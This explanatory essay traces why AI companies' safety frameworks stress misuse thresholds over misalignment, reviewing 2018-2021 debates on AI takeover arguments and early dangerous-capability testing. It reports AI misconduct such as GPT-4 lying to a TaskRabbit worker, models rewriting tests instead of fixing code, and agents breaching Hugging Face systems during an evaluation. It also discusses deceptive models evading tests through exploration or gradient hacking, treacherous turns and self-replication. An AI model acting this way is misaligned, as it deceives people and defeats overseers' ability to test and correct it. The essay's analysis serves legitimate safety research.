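# Why frontier AI safety frameworks centre on misuse, and whether earlier doubts about misalignment are the cause

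## What safety frameworks are and what is claimed about their origin

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which capabilities would make its models dangerous, and which protections it will put in place before it builds or releases such a model. METR, a research organisation, put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The policies began as voluntary promises and much in them is still voluntary, though California's Senate Bill 53 now requires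 large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

For most of this history, the most detailed thresholds have concerned people who might use AI to build weapons or attack computer networks. Criteria for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes have been vaguer or had weaker consequences. Some critics trace this difference to a reappraisal between 2018 and 2021, when several researchers questioned the classic AI risk argument and drew attention to a wider range of dangers. The classic argument holds that a highly capable AI with slightly wrong goals would probably seek power and displace humanity.

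### From a threat to a decision on release

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains the core of a framework in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company delays the model until they are. As an example, suppose the developer of an invented model, Heron, roughly follows the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

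The work starts before Heron exists, when staff and outside experts describe a threat. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test, so they trace a path from the model to the harm. In Karnofsky's example, few people know how to make a biological weapon, but a model might give amateurs the expert advice they lack, and many more people could then make one.

The developer sets a capability threshold somewhere along that path. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. The test is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they had before. Heron could recite a microbiology textbook without crossing the threshold, because people already had the textbook. OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical",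 for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could do all the engineering work without human help.

The developer then tests Heron. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs basic equipment and access to Heron, give a control group only the equipment, and see who ended up with a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can run laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins, but the Carnegie Endowment describes the usual test as a much cheaper set of questions that is easier than the real task. If Heron does badly on the questions, it is probably far from the threshold, but if it does well, the developer has learned little and needs a harder test. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

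If Heron crosses the line, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. It can train Heron to refuse dangerous requests, run monitors to catch users whom Heron fails to refuse, or limit access to vetted users. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what Heron has learned, because anyone who steals them can train the refusals away.

The last step is a decision by the company's leaders. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Senior leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision. A model that crosses a capability threshold can therefore still be released. Crossing the threshold changes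 what the company has to show, and the company itself judges whether it has shown it.

### The terms, and where they overlap

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. Heron's amateur weapon-maker is one example, and a fraudster who has a model write ten thousand personalised scam letters is another. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that coaches a terrorist through making a nerve agent is a CBRN danger.

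Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, if a user asks Heron to repair a program so that it passes its tests, Heron might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to cover a more serious form, in which models might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

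Autonomy is what a model can do without human direction. A model that rents servers, copies itself onto them and earns the money to pay for them is highly autonomous, but it need not be misaligned. The AI company Magic wrote a threshold for nearly this ability, and its wording covers a model that replicates because someone prompted it to. Autonomy thresholds also cover the automation of AI research.

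Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term both to cases where AI systems actively undermine control and to cases where people passively cede it. For example, an electricity company would passively cede control if it let AI agents run its grid and then lost the last engineers who could run it by hand.

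These categories overlap, most clearly in hacking. A gang could use Heron to break into a hospital's records, or Heron could break into a system on its own because that was the shortest way to finish some unrelated task. Both take the same skill. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it set out safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

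Automated AI research is even harder to classify. Google DeepMind has described the danger as the misuse of models that can speed up AI progress. OpenAI includes the risk that people lose control of the AI system. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does not tie automated AI research to a single pathway and treats it as something that could worsen several other risks at once.

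Companies also have to find out different things about the two risks. For misuse, a company can assume that some people will try to do harm, so it needs to find out whether the model can help them and whether the safeguards hold. For misalignment, it must also find out whether the model would use a dangerous ability unprompted, and how often. Researchers call this the model's propensity. It is hard to test because a model may behave differently when it is being evaluated. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause development if an AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The companies mostly based their thresholds on ability instead.

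### Emphasis, and three ways to measure it

The critics claim that the frameworks give misuse more specific and more binding thresholds than misalignment, that the reappraisal is a cause of this, and that companies were less prepared for misaligned systems as a result. The first claim could be true even if the second or third is false, because the emphasis on misuse could have other causes or have done little damage.

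Anyone can check the part about emphasis by laying the documents side by side, but the answer depends on the measure.

The simplest way to measure how far the frameworks centre on misuse is to count their thresholds. METR's table of the threats each policy covers allows a rough count. Eleven of the twelve companies name chemical or biological weapons, while only three name misalignment or loss of control. That number rises to eight if autonomy and automated AI research are also counted. The result therefore depends as much on how threats are categorised as on the companies' policies.

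Precision is a better measure, though it can mislead too. A tester can work out whom to recruit and what to compare from OpenAI's threshold for novices and known biological threats. Google DeepMind's first level for misalignment gives much less detail. It is a model with enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". But some autonomy thresholds are quite exact. One of OpenAI's tests for "Critical" self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An exact threshold can also be undemanding. xAI's limit for release is that its model be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark of lying under pressure.

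Careful wording about weapons also doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure the risk. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) found that almost all developers agree CBRN is the gravest category, but it found no specific, verifiable metrics for it. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn company thresholds into numbers that an outsider could audit. They had to give up on biology for lack of evidence, but they found a workable threshold for automated AI research, based on the observed pace of AI progress. These findings count against the simple version of the claim, in which misuse is the well-measured danger and everything else is vague.

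The most telling measure is probably what the company must do when a model crosses a threshold, and this can differ a good deal within one document. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated "High" in biology needed tighter security, as well as safeguards against misuse before outsiders could use it. A model rated "High" in self-improvement needed only the tighter security. The ability to survive and replicate without help was only a "research category", and OpenAI's planned response was to make it a full category. Hacking was the exception, because a model rated "High" in it needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that no other category triggered these safeguards. Google DeepMind called its misalignment levels exploratory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)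 quotes the company's statement that it attaches no explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them.

Safety frameworks are "binding" only in a relative sense. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues what its title states, and Anthropic now separates its own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it says it cannot commit to following alone. The fair comparison is between thresholds in the same document at the same date.

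Dates matter because companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic, the first company to publish one, put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks and dropped the category in February 2026. An earlier version of its policy already required the company to identify the most pressing misalignment risks, and explain how it had reduced them, once a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research (Anthropic, 2026). By 2026 the policy also had a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. If the same pattern turned up at other companies and in earlier years, the claim that frameworks centre on misuse would fail, or would hold only for particular companies at particular times.

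### What would show a cause, and what would show harm

Evidence about the cause is harder to find, because companies have seldom explained their choices. Karnofsky (2024) noted in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that companies had not explained the method behind any of the thresholds they had published by then. The best support would be drafts, memos or interviews in which a framework's writers gave the reappraisal as a reason for putting misuse first.

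Personal links are weaker evidence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) acknowledges feedback from Ben Garfinkel, one of the researchers who had questioned the classic argument. This links him to people who grade frameworks rather than to those who wrote them, and the rubric came out a year after Anthropic's first policy.

The causal claim would be weaker if people who worried about misalignment had drawn up much the same list. Karnofsky is close to such a case. He counts assurance against "rogue" AI among the hard protections that a framework should prepare for. Yet of the six thresholds he sketched, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations and one concerns persuasion. Only the sixth, the automation of AI research, is about autonomy. He looked for capabilities that could plausibly lead to very large damage, could be described well enough to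 guide a test, and might arrive soon. Criteria like these may favour misuse even without the reappraisal.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar account in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It says that CBRN and cyber threats have historical precedents, while dangerous autonomous behaviour is new and lacks established methods of assessment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) addresses a more basic obstacle, the lack of an actionable definition of loss of control.

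These explanations do not quite rule out the reappraisal as a cause. Misuse may have become easier to measure partly because researchers had turned towards it after 2018. In that case, the reappraisal shaped the frameworks through the available tests rather than through the reasons anyone gave. To distinguish between these explanations, it would help to know who built the early tests and why, and whether companies where the classic argument remained influential set different thresholds.

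Testing the part about preparedness would require comparing these companies with the same companies under stronger misalignment thresholds, which never existed. Incidents provide some evidence. In 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the revision that followed. Critics would still have to show that a stronger threshold would have added protections that were missing at the time. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had the necessary safeguards but had not applied them where the agents were working, and a threshold for internal use might have caught that failure.

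Companies have sometimes done more than their frameworks required, which is some evidence against the critics. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It had determined that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required a case about misalignment, but it was finding that judgement harder to make with confidence, and it had promised such reports for its more capable models regardless. If companies regularly prepared for more than their thresholds required, the weakness of those thresholds would have mattered less than the critics suppose.

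## 2018 to 2021: doubts about the classic AI risk argument and a wider list of dangers

In 2018 the published case that AI could take over rested on very few texts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had developed much of it in a series of essays, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had later set it out at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of the people who then reappraised it worked on AI risk themselves, several of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

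### The classic argument in six steps

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, restated the argument in a paragraph. As a list of steps, and with the usual names for two of them, it runs like this:

1. An AI system becomes far more capable than any person or any other AI system. This happens quickly, because the system improves its own design or runs on much more hardware.
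2. The system behaves as if it were maximising some goal, since any other behaviour would be irrational.
3. That goal could be almost anything, because intelligence does not bring good values with it (the "orthogonality thesis").
4. People cannot write down a goal that captures everything they value, so the system's goal will differ at least slightly from theirs.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the system tries to gain power and to stop anyone switching it off ("instrumental convergence").
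6. The system is so far ahead that nobody can correct it. It uses the world for its own goal, and little of what people value survives.

In the usual illustration, a factory owner tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes over the world's resources to do so, and the owner cannot stop it.

### Whether one system would leap ahead

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that the standard disaster story starts with a single system making a massive jump in ability. He thought it far from clear that anyone should expect such a jump. He returned to the point in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He discussed the "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world looks much as it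 does today until one laboratory produces a general, humanlike mind. The interview came out in July 2020, but Garfinkel says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that it was recorded about a year earlier, so it belongs with the other criticism of 2019.

Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) explains how much of the classic argument depends on a sudden jump in AI abilities. Without the jump, no single system is likely to get far enough ahead of all the others to take over alone. Developers can also learn by trial and error, because they see weaker systems go wrong before they build stronger ones. A "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its developers once it is strong enough to win, also becomes less likely. If abilities grow gradually, some systems should try this too early and get caught. Adamczewski credits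 Garfinkel with many of these ideas, so the two shouldn't count as independent critics.

Misalignment could still be dangerous without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and Adamczewski didn't claim otherwise. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had already described how the danger could develop gradually. In Christiano's version, as Ngo summarises it, AI systems come to run the most important companies and earn most of the money. A company or country that slows down to align its systems more closely with its own values falls behind its competitors. Eventually the systems' decisions become too complex for people to judge, and nobody can correct the differences between the systems' values and human ones.

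Adamczewski asked why people in this story wouldn't fix the misalignment early, while the systems were still weak. A reader of his summary on the forum LessWrong replied that an early system might be misaligned and still useful, because it was "aligned enough" at that level of ability. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter disagreement about the remedy and some countries speeding up research while others banned it. The first reply seems stronger, because a company has little reason to withdraw a product that mostly works, particularly if nobody knows how to build a better one.

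People can also doubt that a sudden leap will happen and still prepare for it. A third reader thought that many people who worried about such a leap put its probability below one half. The doubts of 2018 and 2019 gave them a reason to lower that probability, but only a large reduction would have changed what they worked on.

### From what is possible to what is probable

The middle of the classic argument is that a capable system could have nearly any goal, and that nearly any goal would give it a reason to seek power. Garfinkel objected in the 80,000 Hours interview that this doesn't show that the systems people actually build will probably seek power, because developers do not pick a system at random from all the possible ones. Most possible mixtures of chemicals would do a patient no good and many would be fatal, but this is little evidence about the medicines in a pharmacy, because chemists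 and regulators chose them. To judge how likely a system is to seek power, one needs to know how good the selection process is.

In his talk, Garfinkel offered some evidence about that process. In the paperclip story, the system is already highly intelligent when somebody gives it a goal. Machine learning is more or less the reverse, because developers give a system feedback while its abilities grow. These systems also learn tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter. Perhaps they could learn human preferences in the same way, and then it would matter much less that nobody can write those preferences down.

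A good reply to this is what Ngo calls the target loading problem, which he credits to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Even if people knew exactly what they wanted a superintelligent system to do, they would not know how to make it try to do that. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans care about many other things. Similarly, a system could learn to behave well on every training example and still have picked up a goal that leads it to act differently in new situations. The helicopter flying example doesn't settle the matter, because the worry is about what the system is trying to do rather than how well it can learn a skill.

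A defender of the classic argument could also say that the machine learning of 2018 was irrelevant because the argument concerns far more capable systems. Perhaps no system could be that capable without pursuing goals. This might be right, but it makes the argument hard to test before such systems exist.

A disaster may therefore still be probable even if the argument fails to establish that it is. Garfinkel said that none of his concerns was decisive, that he was not a technical researcher, and that better unpublished arguments might exist. He was criticising the published case, most of which was older than the rise of deep learning and relied on abstract ideas such as "optimization power". Few sceptics had answered that case in detail either. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic response, agreed that the field had no good critics and concluded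 that the field needed to clarify and strengthen its case.

### Different reasons for the same concern

Meanwhile, people worried about AI for different reasons. After a conference in 2019, Ngo counted at least six arguments, each of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. Three of them were the classic argument, the target loading problem and Christiano's gradual story. The fourth was that no human could safely hold absolute power over the long run, so an AI that faithfully carried out one person's values would not be safe either. The fifth was misuse and the general fragility of a world with very powerful technology. The sixth was that AI would have such large effects that it was worth trying to steer.

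Garfinkel thought such variety could be a bad sign, because if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, some of the reasoning may be motivated. He called this "justification drift" and admitted to some of it himself. He had first become interested in AI because of the risk of accidents, but by 2018 he gave relatively more weight to political instability and war.

Ngo shared the worry but gave a reason to discount it, which he credits to Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have feared deliberate use, an accidental launch, a runaway chain reaction or political upheaval. They would have disagreed about the reason, and one of the fears was baseless, but they would have been right to worry. An early participant in the field replied to Ngo's post on the Alignment Forum that the first writers on AI risk had held many of these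 concerns about AI all along and had just written up the classic argument more clearly than the others.

Ngo himself remained concerned about misalignment after this reappraisal, and he restated the case for worrying about it. He later added a note to the post saying that the first three arguments, and part of the last, were facets of a single one, which he calls the "second species" argument. In this argument, humans control the world because of their intelligence, so if they build something much more intelligent, they should expect it to control their future unless they find a reliable way to prevent this. This version doesn't depend on a sudden jump or a perfect maximiser.

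### Misuse and structure

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known work on misuse from these years, appeared in February 2018, before most of this criticism. Its 26 authors, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, included Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei had also been a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which is about accidents and which Garfinkel recommended to his audience, so some people were clearly interested in both kinds of risk.

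The 2018 report looked about five years ahead and covered digital, physical and political security. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and therefore more common, make some new ones possible, and make attacks more precisely targeted and harder to trace. For example, scam letters that were mass-produced but personalised would be both cheaper and better targeted. The report recommended that researchers think about harmful uses of their work before publishing it, and that they borrow practices from computer security, such as having a team attack a system to find its weaknesses. Biological weapons, which have since become central to safety frameworks, were not among its main scenarios.

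The paper deliberately left out dangers that need no malicious actor, such as a race between developers who cut corners on safety. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) discussed these dangers in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. They wrote that it had become usual to divide AI risks into misuse, such as fake videos made for political disruption, and accidents. In an accident, a system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misalignment belongs under accidents in this scheme, alongside much more ordinary failures.

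Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the categories of accident and misuse both draw attention to the last step before the harm, and to one person or system that could have behaved differently. Their main example of what this misses is the railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example shows what a structural risk would look like.

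AI could have similar effects even if it isn't used in weapons. A country deters nuclear attack partly by keeping some weapons hidden, so that it can strike back. If AI made it easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a government might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

Structures also affect how people build AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineering might have helped, but so would weaker incentives to take the risk.

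This third category is hard to fit into a company's safety framework. A tester can check whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but no test of the model alone can show whether it will unsettle relations between nuclear powers. If the reappraisal did influence companies, they took up the part about malicious users far more readily than the part about structure.

### Krueger's objection to the split

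In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger argues that it is harmful to divide existential risks (x-risks) from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, into accidents and misuse. He thinks most of these risks are structural, as with climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He expects negligence encouraged by competition, which he thinks neither term describes. In his view, "misuse" suggests a villain who planned the outcome, while "accident" suggests bad luck and so excuses developers who should have known better.

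Several AI safety researchers disagreed with Krueger in the comments. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" makes it sound as if nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes and one that does so on their orders, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of catastrophe means the second. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, two countries might each order their AI systems to win a war, and the systems might obey and kill everyone in the crossfire.

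Krueger says explicitly in his post that structural risk can involve an out-of-control AI, though the post can be misread as a case for paying less attention to misaligned AI. He recommends *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe. A misaligned system might cause a catastrophe after competition led somebody to release it. On this view, a threshold for misalignment and a rule against racing address two parts of the same problem.

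### What researchers thought was likely

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), gives direct evidence of what the wider field believed, which arguments in essays do not. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

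Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In the first, a single system rapidly takes over, much as in *Superintelligence*. In the second, many systems that seek influence escape human control together. In the third, people gradually lose control of the future as AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure but not quite what anyone wants. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

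The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Misuse therefore got about as much as any single misalignment scenario. But three of the five scenarios involved misalignment, so misaligned AI as a whole probably got considerably more weight than misuse. This is only a rough inference, because medians can't simply be added. Respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest, since 96% of them gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less.

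The classic scenario no longer dominated, which fits the reappraisers' account that the field's reasons had become more varied. Much of the change, though, was from one misalignment scenario to several. The numbers also don't measure how likely a catastrophe was, because they all assume that one happened.

Joseph Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to answer that question for misaligned AI. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) can be read as a response to the complaint about possibility and probability, because it gives a probability for every step. He considered systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their situation well enough to see how power would help them. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the whole sequence has to happen by 2070.

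| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

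The product of these figures is about 5%. The argument doesn't need one system to get far ahead of all the others, so the main doubt about the classic version doesn't apply to it. Garfinkel's remarks about faces and helicopters are most relevant to the difficulty of alignment, which has one of the two lowest figures in the table.

Small changes to the individual estimates change the total considerably. If both of the 40% figures were 60%, the total would be close to 12%. Carlsmith became more worried, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He has continued to criticise arguments on his own side. His paper *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

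### What the reappraisers recommended

None of these writers advised people to do less alignment work. Garfinkel said in 2018 that he was fairly optimistic about both AI safety and AI governance. He thought fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on either with the very long term in mind, and that the two fields stood "head and shoulders above most areas you might choose to work in". In his later 80,000 Hours interview, he still supported expanding the field of AI safety, and he wanted the arguments studied more closely. He suggested interviewing worried researchers and writing down their reasons, and was reluctant to recommend any substantial government policy at that stage.

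He was just as critical of the alternatives to the classic argument. He thought that AI might make war more likely, but that hardly anyone had studied whether it would, and that even a fairly large war might not change the very long-run future. Adamczewski likewise found that the arguments about misuse, war and competition were less detailed than the older arguments and rarely concerned existential harm. He asked researchers to say which risks motivated them, partly because the answer affects what safety work they should do.

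Ngo wanted research agendas to state the problem they addressed and the assumptions they needed. He also asked for more descriptions of how people might deploy advanced AI, with a threat model for each. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said a structural perspective should complement the accident and misuse perspectives. They wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers, and governments to start work on shared rules before the risks became urgent. Clarke and colleagues said their survey covered only what might go wrong, not what to do about it.

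Garfinkel did allow for a smaller commitment. He was speaking to a movement that was deciding how much of its money and talent to devote to AI, and he said the right amount depended on the strength of arguments that mostly weren't "very fleshed out yet". Someone who agreed with him and waited for better arguments without hearing any could reasonably have moved to another cause, but that cause might as easily have been pandemics or nuclear war as the misuse of AI.

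## 2022 and 2023: dangerous-capability tests and the first scaling policy

Garfinkel and other sceptics had asked for better arguments about AI takeover. In 2022 a small team led by Beth Barnes began to look for evidence instead, by testing whether existing models had the abilities they would need to take over. The team was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, and was called ARC Evals until it became METR.

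In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk for the effective altruism movement, Barnes considered why a company might release a model that could destroy humanity. Its leaders might wrongly believe that the model was safe. Or they might know it was risky but expect somebody else to do something dangerous if they held back. A good test could correct the mistake in the first case and give competitors something specific to agree on in the second.

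### Whether GPT-4 could sustain itself

OpenAI gave ARC Evals access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. ARC Evals tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, which is one form of power-seeking. The idea for the test came from the classic argument. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) repeats that argument's step about instrumental convergence almost unchanged.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Barnes explained why the team concentrated on takeover rather than on misuse by people. Most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide when to use them, but a power-seeking system could carry on without anyone. But Barnes didn't think the two dangers were entirely separate. If an AI were very good at making biological weapons, its easiest route to power might be to give instructions to some confused humans.

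The testers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether the program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They also tested it on smaller tasks, such as sending a fraudulent email to a particular person, hiding traces on a server, or installing an open-source language model on a new server.

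In one of these tasks, which became famous, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to ask for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment.

GPT-4 acted less independently in this episode than it seems to have. It had no good way to use the internet, so a person browsed on its instructions. Barnes defended this help because other people were already building browsing tools, some of which they soon released. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective account of the test, describes heavy human support and says that a researcher had prompted the model before it chose to hire someone. In other tests, people chose the best of several actions the model proposed, or corrected its factual mistakes,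 to see whether it would succeed without those faults. Such help makes sense for finding the most a model could do, but it makes any single success hard to interpret.

Even with this help, GPT-4 failed. For example, it could describe every stage of a phishing campaign, but it tried to send the email before building the website that the email linked to. ARC Evals concluded that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. This result was preliminary, because the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and did not have access to the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle more text at once and was better at solving problems, and both differences could have changed the result.

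ARC Evals published a fuller method in August 2023, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. The tested agents, which used GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, completed only the easiest tasks, and ARC Evals called the work a pilot study. The definition doesn't require a model to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) later used a test that was stricter in this respect, and reported systems that copied their own weights onto another machine and ran there.

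The replication test came from a worry about misalignment, but it didn't measure misalignment. The ability to replicate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. A misaligned system could do great harm from inside the company that built it, and a system that can pay for its own servers may have no harmful goals. ARC Evals also pointed out that this ability would make an AI more dangerous both in the hands of malicious people and after a severe failure of alignment.

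OpenAI had other experts test whether GPT-4 could help people seeking weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. It was likely to be most helpful to people without scientific training. But many of its answers, particularly the longer ones, were vague or wrong, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them.

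In early 2023, one document covered both kinds of testing. The weapons tests already compared a person using the model with the same person using a search engine, as later thresholds would. The autonomy test had a clearer definition of success. Neither kind of test came with a rule for what OpenAI would do if GPT-4 passed.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that companies use such tests to decide whether to train and release a model. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes, and included both Christiano and Garfinkel. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

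"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) divided the tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations assess whether a model could do extreme harm, while alignment evaluations assess how inclined it would be to do so.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. One concerns weapons and another cyberattacks. The rest are deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-term planning, building AI systems, situational awareness, and "self-proliferation", which resembles the ability that ARC Evals tested. Most of these would be useful to a malicious person, but situational awareness is on the list mainly because it could help a misaligned system evade oversight. Companies later chose a narrower set, so this list alone doesn't explain why their frameworks gave so much space to weapons.

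To combine the tests cautiously, Shevlane and colleagues recommended that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and equally strong assurance that the model would behave as intended.

They expected the assurance about behaviour to be the hardest part. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being switched off is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. They suggested testing models in many different settings, setting traps that might expose a misaligned model, and examining what happens inside the model. They also warned that developers who kept discarding models that failed the tests might end up selecting models that were good at deceiving them.

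The paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, left structural risks out of its scope. It described them as important but so dependent on society that testing a model would reveal little about them.

### Why ability came first

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (March 2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the most detailed case for starting with capabilities. Hubinger welcomed tests like the one on GPT-4 but thought they would not work for alignment, because a deceptive model could easily behave well whenever someone was watching. It would have more trouble hiding an ability if testers trained it on the task.

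A reader of the post offered an explanation. Training penalises a model that pretends to be incapable, because it gets the task wrong, but has nothing to correct in a model that pretends to be aligned, because that model gives the answers its trainers want.

Hubinger, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, worked this out in July for different kinds of test:

- **Testing a model as it is.** The testers ask questions and record the answers. This fails if the model recognises the test and chooses its answers accordingly. A cautious model could even behave well until it saw something that testers cannot fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for them to solve.
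- **Training it by reward, then testing it.** The testers might reward a model each time it manages to set up servers and train another model on them. The weakness is "exploration hacking", in which the model never tries the actions that would succeed, so there is never a success to reward.
- **Training it on examples, then testing it.** The testers might write many questions about biological weapons, train the model on half of them and test it on the rest. To hide its ability here, the model would have to interfere with the way training changes it. Hubinger calls this "gradient hacking" and thinks it would be very difficult until models were far beyond human ability.

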